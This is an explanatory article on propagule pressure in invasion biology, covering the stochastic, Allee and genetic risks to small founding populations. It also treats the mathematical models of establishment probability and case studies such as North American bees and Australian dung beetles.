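# Propagule pressure and the establishment of introduced species

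## What propagule pressure is

Propagule pressure is the number of individuals of a species that people release, on purpose or by accident, in a place where the species is not native, counted over all releases. Most introduced populations die out, but a minority last, and some of those displace native species, threaten health or cost a great deal of money. Why some populations survive is one of the main questions in invasion biology, and propagule pressure is one of the leading answers. The central finding is that populations that start with more individuals are more likely to survive.

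Introduced populations often fail to establish, even when people try hard to help them. *Time-lag in extinction dynamics in experimental populations* gives a success rate of about 10% for invasive weeds and up to 30% for conservation programmes and classical biological control (the release of a pest's natural enemies to control it). Conservationists and biocontrol workers choose their sites carefully, so a hostile climate or a lack of food should explain fewer of their failures. Most of their releases still fail, which suggests that something about the founding group also matters.

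Tim Blackburn's *What makes a successful alien introduction?* compares the European starling and the European robin, both of which people released in New Zealand. Only the starling is still there. Perhaps starlings are better colonists, or New Zealand suits them better, or more of them were released. Each explanation has its own research literature, and the work on propagule pressure concerns the third.

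### The stages of an invasion

An invasion happens in steps, and a species can fail at any of them. Zoologists used to describe these steps as a series of stages, and botanists as a series of barriers. *A proposed unified framework for biological invasions* (Blackburn, Pyšek and colleagues, 2011) combined the two schemes into one with four stages.

A biological invasion begins with transport, which takes a species across the oceans or mountains that had confined it. The second stage is introduction, when the organism is released or escapes into the new environment. Many organisms never reach this stage, such as most house plants, which live far outside their native range but stay in their pots. Others are never kept in captivity, such as the marine animals that ships carry in their ballast water and discharge into a harbour. The third stage is establishment, which botanists call naturalization,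 when the released individuals survive, breed and form a population that sustains itself without further releases. In the last stage, spread, their descendants move away from the point of release and face conditions less and less like those where they started.

Some schemes add a fifth stage, impact, for the harm an invader does. Blackburn and colleagues leave it out, arguing that harm does not depend on the earlier stages. They cite a single fox that reached Garden Island in Western Australia and had an effect without founding a population.

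Ecologists use propagule pressure mainly to explain establishment. The number of individuals released sets a population's starting size, and a small population is easily wiped out by chance events that a large one would survive. Some ecologists also apply the idea to later stages of invasion. Daniel Simberloff argued in his review *Role of Propagule Pressure in Biological Invasions* (2009) that it matters for spread as well. In *Expanding the Propagule Pressure Concept to Understand the Impact of Biological Invasions*, Ricciardi, Jones and colleagues (2011) tried to extend it to harm, though they found the data scarce and ambiguous. The evidence is much more extensive for establishment than for spread or harm.

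Most definitions of establishment require a population to persist for several generations. Individuals may live for years in a new place, and even raise young, while the population slowly shrinks. A pair of parrots nesting in a city park is therefore weak evidence of an established population.

Blackburn and colleagues point out that to learn what helps a species through a stage, researchers have to compare the species that passed that stage with those that failed at it. A list of established species cannot show what establishment requires because it leaves out failed introductions. Nobody recorded the failures of stowaways, and good records are rare even for deliberate releases. Moulton and Cropper (2019) write in *Propagule pressure does not consistently predict the outcomes of exotic bird introductions* that very few groups of organisms apart from birds have usable records of where and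 when people released them. This is why birds appear so often in the literature on propagule pressure, and why a result from birds needs checking in other organisms.

### Counting the founders

A propagule is any individual, seed, egg or fragment that can help to found a population. The founders are the individuals that people release. Suppose an importer brings 100 birds of one species to an island. The importer might release them all on one morning, or release ten a year for ten years. Both plans release the same number of birds, but they could easily end differently. A storm in the first week might kill every bird in the single release and only a tenth of the birds in the staggered one, while a group of ten may be too small to establish a population.

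Ecologists keep the parts of the total separate for this reason. *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions* (Cassey, Delean and colleagues, 2018) defines propagule size as the number of individuals in one release and propagule number as the number of separate releases. Propagule pressure, also called introduction effort, combines the two. The single release has a propagule size of 100 and a propagule number of one, while the staggered plan has a size of 10 and a number of ten. Both have a propagule pressure of 100.

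Suppose the 100 birds belong to five species, with 20 of each. The propagule pressure for each species falls to 20, and the number of species introduced rises from one to five. Lockwood, Cassey and Blackburn (2009), in *The more you introduce the more you get*, called this second quantity colonization pressure. They wanted a separate name because researchers had been using "propagule pressure" in at least three senses. Propagule pressure affects whether a given species will establish, while colonization pressure affects how many introduced species a place will end up with. An island with ten established foreign bird species may be very easy to invade, or it may have that many because a hundred species were introduced and ninety failed to establish.

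In practice, propagule pressure and colonization pressure tend to rise together, since a busier port receives more individuals and more species. Ricciardi and colleagues count the variety of species and genetic types as one form of propagule pressure, which they call "propagule richness", so their use of the term includes colonization pressure. The glossary of IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses the state of biodiversity, gives two definitions of *propagule pressure*. One covers the number of individuals per introduction and the frequency of introductions. The other adds the quality of the propagules. Quality matters because a half-starved bird is less likely to found a population, but it is much harder to measure than the number of birds.

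Some plant ecologists use "propagule size" for the physical dimensions of a seed, so that a coconut palm has a large propagule size and an orchid a tiny one, regardless of how many seeds are introduced. Ricciardi and colleagues prefer "propagule abundance" for the number of individuals to avoid this confusion. They also restrict propagule pressure to arrivals from outside, which excludes the seeds and young that an invader produces once it has established, such as the seed that a field of thistles spreads to neighbouring fields.

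### Probability, odds and logarithmic scales

Most studies of propagule pressure report their results as odds and plot the number of founders on a logarithmic scale. This can mislead readers who mistake the odds for probabilities or read the scale as linear.

The probability of establishment is the share of releases that succeed. The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. Moulton and Cropper re-analysed a database of 832 bird introductions, of which 67 involved just two birds. Eighteen of those succeeded and 49 failed, so the probability of success was 18 out of 67, or 0.27, and the odds were 18 to 49, or 0.37. The two numbers are close at low probabilities, but the odds grow much faster as the probability approaches 1. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to odds of 1, 0.9 to odds of 9, and 0.99 to odds of 99.

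Statisticians like odds because they can keep doubling, whereas a probability can't exceed 1, so a 60% chance of success can never double. But a multiple of the odds sounds more dramatic than the change in probability it represents. Suppose a release of 10 animals has a one in ten chance of establishing, and every tenfold increase in founders multiplies the odds by 11, which is about what Cassey and colleagues estimated from experiments. The odds start at 1 to 9, or 0.11. They rise to 1.22 with 100 founders, a probability of 0.55, and to 13.4 with 1,000 founders, a probability of 0.93. The odds rise elevenfold each time, but the probability rises by a factor of 5.5 and then by a factor of less than two.

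The phrase "every tenfold increase" implies a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiplications rather than equal additions, so 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. (Their logarithms to base ten are 1, 2 and 3.) It makes sense to measure founders by proportion because ten extra animals double a group of ten but hardly change a group of a thousand. The numbers also vary enormously. The database that contains those pairs of birds also lists 4,114,235 common pheasants, and on an ordinary axis long enough to include the pheasants, every release of fewer than a thousand birds would look like zero. The logarithmic axis runs only from 0.3 for a pair to 6.6 for the pheasants.

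### How the idea arose

Ecologists were slow to study how the number of arriving individuals affects an introduced species' chances, though it seems obvious that a small group of settlers is at risk of dying out. Charles Elton, whose 1958 book on invasions is often treated as the beginning of the field, knew that the movement of propagules shaped the distribution of species. But as Ricciardi and colleagues recount, the concept of propagule pressure came many years later. In the mid-1980s the Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment, an international body, drew up the research agenda that started modern invasion biology. The agenda covered why some species become invasive, why some habitats are prone to invasion, and how managers could use the answers, but it left out how many individuals had arrived.

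People in applied fields had noticed this sooner. In an interview for *Invasion of the ecosystem snatchers*, a 2026 episode of the podcast Big Biology, Simberloff recalled that a couple of papers on biological control had stated explicitly that anyone who wants an introduced insect to establish should release a fair number of them. Medical writers had the related idea that some pathogens cause illness only above a certain quantity. Ecologists studying accidental invasions had less reason to think in these terms because nobody had counted the arrivals.

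Studies of birds introduced to New Zealand reported that the number of individuals released was the main influence on whether a species took hold, and later work extended the claim to the rest of the world. Lockwood, Cassey and Blackburn (2005), in *The role of propagule pressure in explaining species invasion*, then proposed propagule pressure as a key element in why some introduced populations fail and others succeed. Other consistent predictors had proved hard to find, which may help explain why the paper has gathered more than 1,600 citations. Ricciardi and colleagues (2011) described the growth of interest in the subject over the previous decade as exponential.

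*A conceptual classification scheme of invasion science* (Musseau, Bernard-Verdier and colleagues, 2024) uses a list of 39 major hypotheses in the field, including propagule pressure. Thirty-four of the 39 concern what makes non-native species succeed.

### Species, place and event

Most explanations of why introduced species establish fall into three groups. Some concern the species, such as how fast it breeds or whether it can eat many foods. Others concern the place, including its climate, the predators and competitors already there, and partners such as pollinators. The rest concern the release event, and propagule pressure is the best known of these. The groups overlap. For example, a mild winter is a feature of the place, but whether it helps depends on the climate in the species' native range, so the match between the two climates concerns both the species and the place.

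The mid-1980s agenda covered species and places but left out individual introductions. This was a serious gap, because the same species can fail in a place and later succeed there, as starlings did in New York and pines did in the fynbos, the shrubland of South Africa's Cape. Since the species and the place were the same each time, at least part of the difference must lie in the circumstances of each attempt. Simberloff said in the Big Biology interview that a number of notorious invaders had died out once or twice before they succeeded, and that researchers who looked closely at the records concluded that the number of individuals mattered a lot. Attempts can also differ in other ways, such as when one release is followed by a drought and the next by a wet spring. Moulton and Cropper add that a group may contain too many males, consist of old or inbred animals, or have spent too long in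 transit, none of which can be seen from a bare count of founders.

Almost everyone accepts that all three kinds of factor matter, but researchers disagree about how to rank them. Moulton and Cropper accept the threefold division but reject the view that propagule pressure is the strongest predictor, and they think the historical bird records are too crude to support it. Blackburn, who helped make the case for propagule pressure, has since reported a mixed result. He and his colleagues analysed more than 4,000 introductions of over 700 bird species, and he writes in *What makes a successful alien introduction?* that features of the environment explained most of the variation in success, but that species traits and the size of the founding population were also important.

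These positions are closer than they sound. An effect can appear in almost every group of organisms studied and still account for only a modest share of the differences between releases. Tropical birds released in the Arctic will die whether there are ten or a thousand of them, but in a tolerable climate a thousand may have a much better chance of establishing than ten.

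## Why small founding populations die out

A small group can die out even in a suitable place. *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations* calls this the small population problem and attributes it to chance demographic, environmental and genetic events, and to the difficulties individuals face when few others of their species are nearby. Extra founders protect against some of these causes better than others.

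### Chance births and deaths

Demographic stochasticity is chance variation in how many offspring individuals produce and when they die. For example, one bird may lose its nest to a rat while its neighbour raises a full brood. These chance differences average out among thousands of birds, but a few losses in a row can wipe out a group of four.

The effect of extra founders follows from a short calculation. Suppose each founder starts its own line of descendants, and each line eventually dies out with probability q, whatever happens to the others. The population dies out only if every line does. With two founders the probability of that is q × q, and with N founders it is q^N. The probability of establishment is therefore

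1 − q^N

Duncan, Cassey and colleagues (2019) use the same formula in *A general model for alien species richness*, but write it in terms of 1 − q, the probability that a founder's line survives. That probability depends on how well the species suits the place, whereas N depends mostly on what people do.

Finding q requires a model of births and deaths. The simplest is the birth-death process, in which every individual reproduces without a mate at a constant rate b and dies at a constant rate d. In *Biological applications of the theory of birth-and-death processes*, Novozhilov, Karev and Koonin cite an 1874 study by Watson and Galton on the extinction of human families as an early recognition that chance matters to population growth.

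Consider a single founder. It dies before reproducing with probability d/(b + d), which ends the line. Otherwise it gives birth first, with probability b/(b + d), and there are now two individuals in the position the founder was in at the start. Both of their lines die out with probability q². Adding the two routes to extinction gives

q = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)] × q²

which rearranges to (1 − q)(d − bq) = 0. The solutions are q = 1 and q = d/b, and the smaller one is correct, because the probability that the line has died out starts at zero and climbs only until it reaches the first solution. So if births outpace deaths, q is the death rate divided by the birth rate. *Bet-hedging against demographic fluctuations* (2017) gives the same ratio as the extinction risk of a population with one founder.

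If the birth rate is 1.1 and the death rate is 1.0 per average lifetime, the population tends to grow by about 10% each lifetime, and q is 1.0/1.1, or 0.91. A single founder then has a 9% chance of establishing a population, ten founders have a 61% chance, and fifty have a 99% chance. Most lines that die out do so early. Novozhilov and colleagues also give the probability that a line has died out by a particular time. With these rates, the probability for a single founder's line is 49% after one average lifetime and 86% after ten, compared with 91% in the long run. A line that lasts this long usually has enough members to survive further bad luck.

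The growth rate alone does not determine the risk. Palamara, Carrara and colleagues (2016) explain in *The effects of demographic stochasticity and parameter uncertainty on predicting the establishment* that the difference between the birth and death rates sets the average trend, while their sum sets the size of the chance fluctuations around it. A species with a birth rate of 0.2 and a death rate of 0.1 has the same average growth rate as one with rates of 1.1 and 1.0, but its q is only 0.5, so a single founder succeeds half the time and a group of ten succeeds 99.9% of the time.

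If the birth rate does not exceed the death rate, q is 1 and the population eventually dies out, however many founders it has. This is true even when the two rates are equal, because the population's size drifts up and down at random until it hits zero. Extra founders only delay extinction. *Stochastic models of population extinction* (Ovaskainen and Meerson, 2010) gives a formula in which the survival time of a declining population grows with the logarithm of its starting size. With a birth rate of 0.9 and a death rate of 1.0, going from 100 founders to 1,000 adds about 23 average lifetimes.

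Predicting whether an introduced species will establish or die out can be hard. Palamara and colleagues simulated an invader competing with resident species and tried to predict whether it would establish from the first four days of counts. In one case where the invader should have established, their method had an 88% chance of predicting this correctly when they knew its birth rate, death rate and maximum population size. The chance fell to 65% when they had to estimate those quantities too.

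The formula also leaves out crowding. In a finite habitat every population dies out eventually, but Ovaskainen and Meerson report that the expected time to extinction grows exponentially with the number of individuals the habitat can support. If chance births and deaths were the only threat, large populations would practically never die out.

### Bad years

Large populations can also die out, mainly because their members share the same weather, food supply and enemies. Variation in conditions that affects all individuals at a place together is called environmental stochasticity. For example, a frost that kills every lizard on an island eliminates the population whether it numbers ten or two hundred. The formula 1 − q^N doesn't account for such events because it assumes that each founder's line survives or dies out independently.

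Suppose each founder has a 10% chance of leaving a surviving line. If that chance is the same in every release, ten founders establish 65% of the time and fifty establish 99.5% of the time. But suppose half of all releases happen in good years, when the chance is 20%, and half in bad years, when it is zero. The average is still 10%, but ten founders establish only 45% of the time and fifty only 50%. Adding more founders to a release cannot raise the figure above 50%, because no founder leaves a surviving line in a bad year. Duncan and colleagues found the same pattern in a more general model, in which the chance of leaving a surviving line varied smoothly between releases. For the same reason, it can matter whether people release the founders together or spread them over several attempts.

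Conditions keep varying after the release, and this slows population growth. If a population grows by 50% in good years and shrinks by 40% in bad ones, and the two are equally common, 100 animals become 150 after a good year and 90 after the bad year that follows. After ten such pairs of years, only about 35 are left. The average of the two multipliers, 1.5 and 0.6, is 1.05, but long-run growth depends on their geometric mean, the constant yearly multiplier that would give the same result, which here is 0.95. A species can therefore have more births than deaths in an average year and still be heading for extinction. In the continuous version of this calculation, *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory* (2022) gives the long-run growth rate as the mean rate minus half its variance across years.

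Size also protects a population less against bad years than against individual bad luck. Ovaskainen and Meerson report that under strong environmental stochasticity, a population's expected survival time rises as a power of the habitat's capacity instead of exponentially. Doubling the capacity might only double the survival time, and the effect is smaller if growth is slow and conditions vary a lot. They add that this result is well established only for populations whose growth rate is close to zero.

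Theoretical studies disagree on whether clustering good and bad years raises the overall risk of extinction. It might, because a population that could survive one drought may not survive three in a row, but at least one experiment found the opposite. In *Temporal autocorrelation in host density increases establishment success of parasitoids*, laboratory populations of parasitoids (insects whose young feed on a host and kill it) died out less often when the supply of hosts stayed similar from one generation to the next. Environmental variability had only a moderate influence on extinction in that experiment, while the number of founding females was strongly related to whether a population survived its first generation.

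*Pace and parity predict the short‐term persistence of small plant populations* compares demographic and environmental stochasticity. Adding about 385 individuals to the founding population cut the odds of extinction by 78% under demographic stochasticity alone and, as expected, by less (68%) under environmental stochasticity alone. The reduction was 90% when both acted together, so the benefit of a larger founding population does not simply fall as environmental stochasticity contributes more to the risk of extinction.

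### Allee effects

Individuals often do worse alone than in a large group. Ecologists call this an Allee effect, after W. C. Allee, who studied cooperation among animals. The causes described so far would threaten a small population even without this effect.

Finding a mate is the most obvious difficulty. Pollinators visit small patches of plants less often, and the eggs and sperm that some seabed animals release into the water may never meet if the parents are too far apart. According to *The spread of non‐native species*, males may also pair with females of a more common species when females of their own species are scarce. Small groups may also be worse at finding food together or defending themselves against predators. Even prey that don't defend themselves are safer in large groups, because predators can eat only so much. Roth and Schreiber (2014), in *Pushed beyond the brink*, cite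 a field study of English oaks in which insects destroyed up to 90% of the acorns when the crop was small and as few as 30% when it was large.

If the effect is strong enough, there is a critical population size below which the population tends to shrink. Roth and Schreiber use a simple model of mating in which the share of females that find a mate is x/(h + x), where x is the density of males and h is the density at which half the females find one. Suppose h is 10, the sexes are equally common, and each mated female leaves two daughters. At a male density of 10, half the females mate and the population exactly replaces itself. At a density of 5, only a third find mates, so the next generation is a third smaller and mates become even harder to find. At a density of 20, two-thirds find mates and the population grows by a third.

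A population can cross the threshold by chance in either direction. *Genetic diversity in introduced populations with Allee effect* (Wittmann, Gabriel and Metzler, 2013) reports simulations in which the critical size was 50. An average individual left 0.67 surviving offspring in a population of 10, 0.91 in a population of 25 and 1.05 in a population of 100. A small group could still grow past 50 through a lucky excess of births, and a group that started somewhat above 50 could fail. The chance of establishment rose steeply around the critical size, so the establishment curve has a different shape from 1 − q^N.

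Variable conditions can even help a population below the threshold. It would be expected to die out under constant conditions, but a few good years may raise it above the threshold. When Roth and Schreiber simulated their mating model 10,000 times for each starting density, the sparsest populations persisted more often in the more variable environments.

It is less clear how common such thresholds are in the wild. Wittmann and colleagues note that biologists have detected Allee effects in many groups of organisms. But Anderson, Gillingham and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Mate‐Finding Allee Effect Be Elicited to Help Eradicate Invasive Mammals?*, write that researchers have measured few of them in nature, partly because species are resilient and partly because it is difficult to show that a mechanism such as failed mating changes the size of a population.

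### Skewed sex ratios and genetic costs

In a sexual species, a small group of founders may by chance include few or no members of one sex. If each founder is equally likely to be male or female, four founders have a one in eight chance of all being the same sex. For ten founders the chance is only one in 512, but milder imbalances are much more common. Six founders split five to one or worse 22% of the time, which leaves at most one breeding couple in a species that forms pairs. The same risk recurs in every generation while the population stays small.

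Koontz, Oldfather and colleagues (2018), in *Parsing propagule pressure*, model the effect of skewed sex ratios in flour beetles separately from ordinary demographic and environmental stochasticity. Their model also includes lasting differences between females, some of which lay far more eggs than others. A small group may happen to contain only poor layers, which makes it more likely to die out than expected from the species' average birth rate.

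A small group of founders also carries little genetic variation. Suppose 5% of the copies of a gene in the source population are a version that helps animals survive cold. Five founders carry ten copies, so there is a 60% chance that none of them has this version. With fifty founders, the chance is below 1%. The population loses more variation by chance in each generation that it stays small. Relatives also soon have to mate with each other, and their young are more likely to inherit the same harmful gene from both parents. The resulting loss of health and fertility is called inbreeding depression.

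These harmful effects take time to appear. In *Time-lag in extinction dynamics in experimental populations*, populations in small habitats died out more often if only a few females had founded them, but the difference emerged only after several generations. Populations with few founders did not fluctuate more in size than those with more founders, which makes demographic stochasticity an unlikely explanation. The study suggests a genetic cause instead, but the evidence for it is indirect, and the number of founders had no such effect in larger habitats.

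Founding populations sometimes do better than a purely demographic model predicts, and genetics may be the reason. Koontz and colleagues found that beetles placed in an unfamiliar habitat established more often and reached larger numbers than simulated beetles. The simulation left out evolution, and the researchers suspect that genetic mechanisms explain the difference.

Allee effects also change which populations survive to be studied. In simulations by Wittmann and colleagues, when the average founding group was small, successful populations kept up to 3.8 times as much of the source population's genetic variation with an Allee effect as without one. This was because only unusually large or fast-growing groups got past the critical size, and such groups lose less variation. When the average group was close to the critical size, the Allee effect reduced variation by up to 6.6%, because populations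 stayed near that size for longer.

### Successes from very few founders

*Lasioglossum leucozonium*, a solitary bee from Europe, is now common in parts of North America. In *Successful Biological Invasion despite a Severe Genetic Load*, Zayed, Constantin and Packer (2007) concluded that the whole North American population most likely descends from one female that had mated once.

The evidence is genetic. A female bee has two copies of each gene, and a male, which hatches from an unfertilised egg, has one. A female that has mated once can therefore bring at most three versions of any gene. Zayed and colleagues examined six stretches of DNA in 254 females and never found more than three versions of any stretch in North America, whereas bees from a single French population had nearly 11 on average. They also simulated a group of 100 founders that lost variation during a long period without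 growth, but the result did not match the observed pattern.

Because it started this way, the bee produces many sterile males. A fertilised egg becomes a female if it inherits two different versions of a particular gene, but a sterile male if the two match. Healthy populations of bees and their relatives usually have nine to 20 versions of the gene, so matches are uncommon. The North American bees have about three, and about 30% of the eggs that should become females become sterile males instead.

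Several things may have helped the bee survive anyway. It collects pollen from many kinds of plant, suffers little from parasites and produces more young than most solitary bees. Females mate before spending the winter underground, so one carried across the Atlantic in soil used as ships' ballast would not have needed to find a mate on arrival. Zayed and colleagues modelled a population with one such founder and found that survival and extinction were both likely. If the population survived and grew for the first two generations, its later risk of extinction was negligible.

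They conclude that chance and the traits of the invader matter more than propagule pressure. One success is weak support for such a general claim. Under the formula 1 − q^N, a single founder has a real chance of success, and nobody knows how many other bees arrived and left no descendants. If a lone mated female had just a 1% chance of founding a population, 100 of them arriving separately would have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. If only one succeeded, the survivors' genes would still trace back to a single female.

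Single females of other insect species have also founded populations that lasted for years. Zayed and colleagues cite a pregnant leaf beetle, *Galerucella calmariensis*, released to control an invasive weed, whose descendants lasted at least five years. A female *Arytainilla spartiophila*, a sap-sucking insect released against broom, founded a population that lasted at least three years.

Many reports of birds establishing from small introductions are poorly documented. King and Reed (2016), in *Successful population establishment from small introductions appears to be less common*, traced 23 reported successes from fewer than 30 birds back to the original documents and found adequate support for only two. In most of the other cases, there was no good record of how many birds people had released, or there had been other releases nearby. One often-repeated example of a population descended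 from two birds came from a report that a pair had nested near a settler's house in New Zealand and spread from there. The report did not say how many birds people had brought to the region. This does not show that all the rejected cases are false, but it is a reason for caution about the 18 successful introductions of two birds in the database that Moulton and Cropper re-analysed.

In the two well-supported cases, people released 20 to 24 Eurasian tree sparrows in St. Louis in 1870 and 11 to 14 canaries on Midway Atoll in the Pacific in 1910. Midway's residents helped the canaries by removing the island's cats beforehand and feeding the birds for years. The canaries raised about 60 young in their first breeding season.

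### Founders that need no mate

Some of these dangers do not apply to organisms that reproduce asexually, such as plants that spread by runners and insects whose unfertilised eggs develop into females. They do not need to find a mate, and a skewed sex ratio cannot stop them breeding. Relatives never mate, so inbreeding depression and the bee's sterile males do not arise. Other things being equal, an asexual species should need fewer founders.

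Zayed and colleagues mention several asexual parasitoid wasps that established in the wild from laboratory stocks founded by one or two females. These wasps show that a population can establish with very little genetic variation. They provide little evidence about the chances of releasing only one or two individuals, because the stocks had multiplied before their release.

Small founding populations of asexual organisms are still vulnerable to chance variation in births and deaths, and to bad years. Their lack of genetic variation may make bad years worse, since a disease or cold spell that kills one member of a clone is likely to kill the others. They can also suffer from Allee effects unrelated to mating, such as those caused by predators or neighbours of another species.

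Korniss and Caraco, in *Spatial Dynamics of Invasion*, simulated two clonal plants competing for space on a grid. The invader spread at a rate of 0.80 and the resident at 0.70, and both died at the same rate. If the plants had been thoroughly mixed, the invader would always have won. But each plant could spread only to adjacent squares, and when a space opened beside a lone invader, residents usually surrounded it and were more likely to fill it. Small clusters of invaders therefore tended to shrink and vanish, and the invasion succeeded only when a cluster happened to grow past a critical size.

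## How the chance of establishment rises with the number of founders

The establishment curve shows how the probability of establishment changes with the number of founders. Ecologists mostly describe it with one of three equations. These can give nearly the same probability for a release of one size but different estimates of how much halving the release would reduce that probability.

### Independent founders

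The simplest curve is the formula from the previous section. If p is the chance that a single founder leaves a surviving line (1 − q in the earlier notation), the probability of establishment with N founders is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

On a linear axis, this curve is steepest at the start and then levels off towards 1. The first founder adds p to the probability of establishment. The second adds a little less, because it makes a difference only if the first one's line dies out, and each later founder adds less still.

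Halving the number of founders changes the probability of failure to its square root. In the earlier example, where each founder has a 9% chance of establishing a population, going from 50 founders to 25 raises the probability of failure from about 1% to about 9%, so the chance of establishment falls only from 99% to 91%. Going from ten founders to five lowers it from 61% to 38%, and going from two to one nearly halves it, from 17% to 9%. Reducing the number of founders therefore reduces the risk of establishment proportionally only when that risk is already low.

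### A curve that allows for Allee effects

The same curve can be written as 1 − exp(−aN), where a is −ln(1 − p), a number close to p when p is small. The National Academies' *Relationship between Propagule Pressure and Establishment Risk*, a chapter of advice on limits for ballast water, explains how Leung, Drake and Lodge extended this version in 2004 by adding a second parameter, c:

P = 1 − exp(−aN^c)

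This form is the Weibull distribution. If c is 1, the founders are independent. If c is above 1, each founder's chances improve as the group grows (an Allee effect), and the curve becomes S-shaped. If c is below 1, extra founders add less than independent founders would. The two parameters have to be estimated together, because a describes a lone founder's chances and c describes how those chances change with the number of founders.

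The three curves below all give ten founders a 61% chance of establishing.

| Founders | c = 0.5 | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 9% | 1% |
| 5 | 49% | 38% | 21% |
| 10 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| 20 | 74% | 85% | 98% |
| 50 | 88% | 99% | almost 100% |

When the risk of establishment is low, halving the number of founders divides that risk by about 2^c. This cuts the risk by about 75% if c is 2, but by only about 30% if c is 0.5.

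Leung, Drake and Lodge (2004), in *Predicting invasions*, tested for an Allee effect in zebra mussels, which recreational boats carry between lakes. They fitted their model to records of which of 1,589 Michigan lakes had mussels between 1992 and 1996, then used it to predict invasions from 1997 to 2001. With an Allee effect, the model gave the lakes that became invaded an average probability of invasion four times as high as the lakes that did not, compared with only twice as high without it. Because the later invasions were not used to fit the model, this is good evidence that the curve was S-shaped. But Leung and colleagues estimated propagule pressure from boat traffic rather than counts of mussels, so some of the curvature could reflect how the number of mussels carried varies with traffic.

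Drake and Lodge (2006), in *Allee Effects, Propagule Pressure and the Probability of Establishment*, modelled how the chance of establishment could change with the number of founders. Their model includes chance births and deaths, a limit on population size, difficulty in finding mates (an Allee effect) and a steady trickle of immigrants. Because a population of limited size always dies out eventually, they calculated the probability that it would reach 100 individuals before it fell to one. Without an Allee effect, this probability rose quickly with the number of founders and levelled off towards 1, and immigration hardly changed the curve. With an Allee effect, small groups did much worse, and the curve could steepen as the number of founders rose. Immigration offset this, and at the highest rate they tried, the curve looked much like one without an Allee effect. An Allee effect might therefore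 not be visible in the establishment curve of a species whose population keeps receiving new arrivals.

By Drake and Lodge's formula, the critical population size at their settings is about 135, so a population that had reached 100 would still tend to shrink without immigrants. Reaching 100 in the model's Allee curves is therefore not quite the same as establishing.

The strength of an Allee effect differs between species. *Chance establishment for sexual, semelparous species* used published estimates to model mating in two invaders, and found a weak effect in apple snails and a strong one in Chinese mitten crabs. The strength can also vary from place to place. The National Academies describe simulations by Kramer and Drake of the water flea *Daphnia magna*, based on laboratory measurements. Without predators, the establishment curve rose less and less steeply from the start, but it became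 S-shaped when midge larvae preyed on the water fleas. A value of c estimated in one lake may therefore be wrong for another.

### Logistic regression

The third equation makes no assumption about how founders live or die. Logistic regression on the logarithm of N assumes that the log odds of establishment follow a straight line:

ln(odds) = intercept + slope × log₁₀ N

The intercept is the log odds of establishment for a single founder, and the slope is the increase in log odds for every tenfold increase in founders. The equation is popular partly because researchers can easily add climate, species or location to it.

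*The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations* reports a slope of 0.33 from a simple regression on the 832 bird introductions. At that slope, a release ten times as large had 1.4 times the odds of establishing, and halving a release lowered the odds by only about 10%. The slope rose to 0.96 once the analysis allowed for differences between kinds of bird and between locations. A release ten times as large then had 2.6 times the odds, and halving a release lowered them by about 25%.

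Even the second slope is shallow compared with what independent founders would produce. When the chance of establishment is low, their odds of establishing are roughly a × N, so ten times as many founders have ten times the odds. When the chance is higher, the odds grow even faster. The elevenfold increase in the experiments that Cassey and colleagues pooled is close to this benchmark. The increase in the bird records is much smaller, which suggests that the releases differed in ways the analysis did not capture.

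When the number of founders is plotted on a logarithmic axis, even the curve for independent founders is S-shaped, because the axis stretches out the small numbers, where the probability is low. An S-shape is a sign of an Allee effect only on a linear axis.

### Why mixed records give flatter curves

In all three equations, the chance of establishment approaches 1 as the number of founders grows. In records that combine many places, it often rises more slowly and seems to level off below 1, because unsuitable sites limit the chance of success, as bad years do.

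Suppose that 40% of the sites where people release a species are suitable and give each founder the 9% chance used earlier, while the other 60% can never support it. A release of N founders at a random site then establishes with probability 0.4 × (1 − 0.91^N). This is about 25% for ten founders and about 40% for fifty, and adding more founders barely raises it further.

An analyst who had data only on releases of ten founders and assumed that all sites were alike would estimate a 2.8% chance per founder. The analyst would then predict that fifty founders establish 76% of the time, almost twice the true figure of 40%. A Weibull-type curve with c at 0.36 fits the results for both ten and fifty founders, but it gives 69% for 500 founders, when the true figure is still 40%. Mixing good and bad sites lowers c, so it can also hide an Allee effect that occurs at every suitable site.

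Pooling species can also flatten the curve, particularly if people release the poorer colonists in larger numbers. *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations* reports that people tended to release game birds in large groups, but that these birds were less likely to establish than others released in the same numbers. When all the species are plotted together, game birds lower the curve at large group sizes. In that analysis, the number of founders alone explained about 12% of the variation in outcomes, while the number of founders, kind of bird and location together explained 48%.

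Duncan, Blackburn and colleagues built this variation into the curve in *Quantifying invasion risk* (2014). They let p differ from one release to the next, following a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The average probability of establishment becomes

P = 1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function, which any statistics program can calculate. The average chance per founder is α/(α + β). For a given average, a smaller total α + β means that releases differ more. With α at 0.1 and β at 1, the average chance per founder is the familiar 9%, but most releases have a much lower chance and a few have a much higher one. Ten founders then establish 25% of the time, fifty 36% and a thousand 52%. This curve has no ceiling below 1, but it climbs so slowly that it may look as if it has one.

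The 2014 paper applied this approach to the bird database. It found that the number of founders mattered, but that many introductions failed because people had released the birds in unfavourable places, where even a large group had little chance of establishing.

### Dung beetles in Australia

The combined effect of the number of founders and the location is easier to see when a single species is released at many sites. Between 1969 and 1984, Australian government scientists released 43 species of dung beetle across the continent to break down cattle dung. *How propagule size and environmental suitability jointly determine establishment success* (Duncan, 2016) analysed 391 releases of two of these species. The scientists had screened the beetles for parasites and disease and released them where dung was plentiful, so climate was a likely reason for differences between sites.

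The first species, *Onthophagus gazella*, established in 223 of 293 releases. Releases ranged from 53 to 7,380 beetles, but the number released predicted almost nothing about the outcome. Temperature in the wettest three months of the year was a strong predictor. All 37 releases at sites averaging below 15°C in those months failed, and all 172 at sites averaging above 25°C succeeded. The number of founders could have made a measurable difference only in a narrow range, roughly 15 to 20°C.

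*Onitis alexis*, the second species, established in 46 of 98 releases, and larger releases were more likely to succeed. The average chance per founder was 0.19%, and it varied little from site to site. If it had been the same at every site, a release of 60 beetles would have established about 11% of the time and a release of 1,000 about 85% of the time. Releases at drier sites were somewhat more likely to succeed, but this was clearer for large releases than for small ones, which were likely to fail anywhere.

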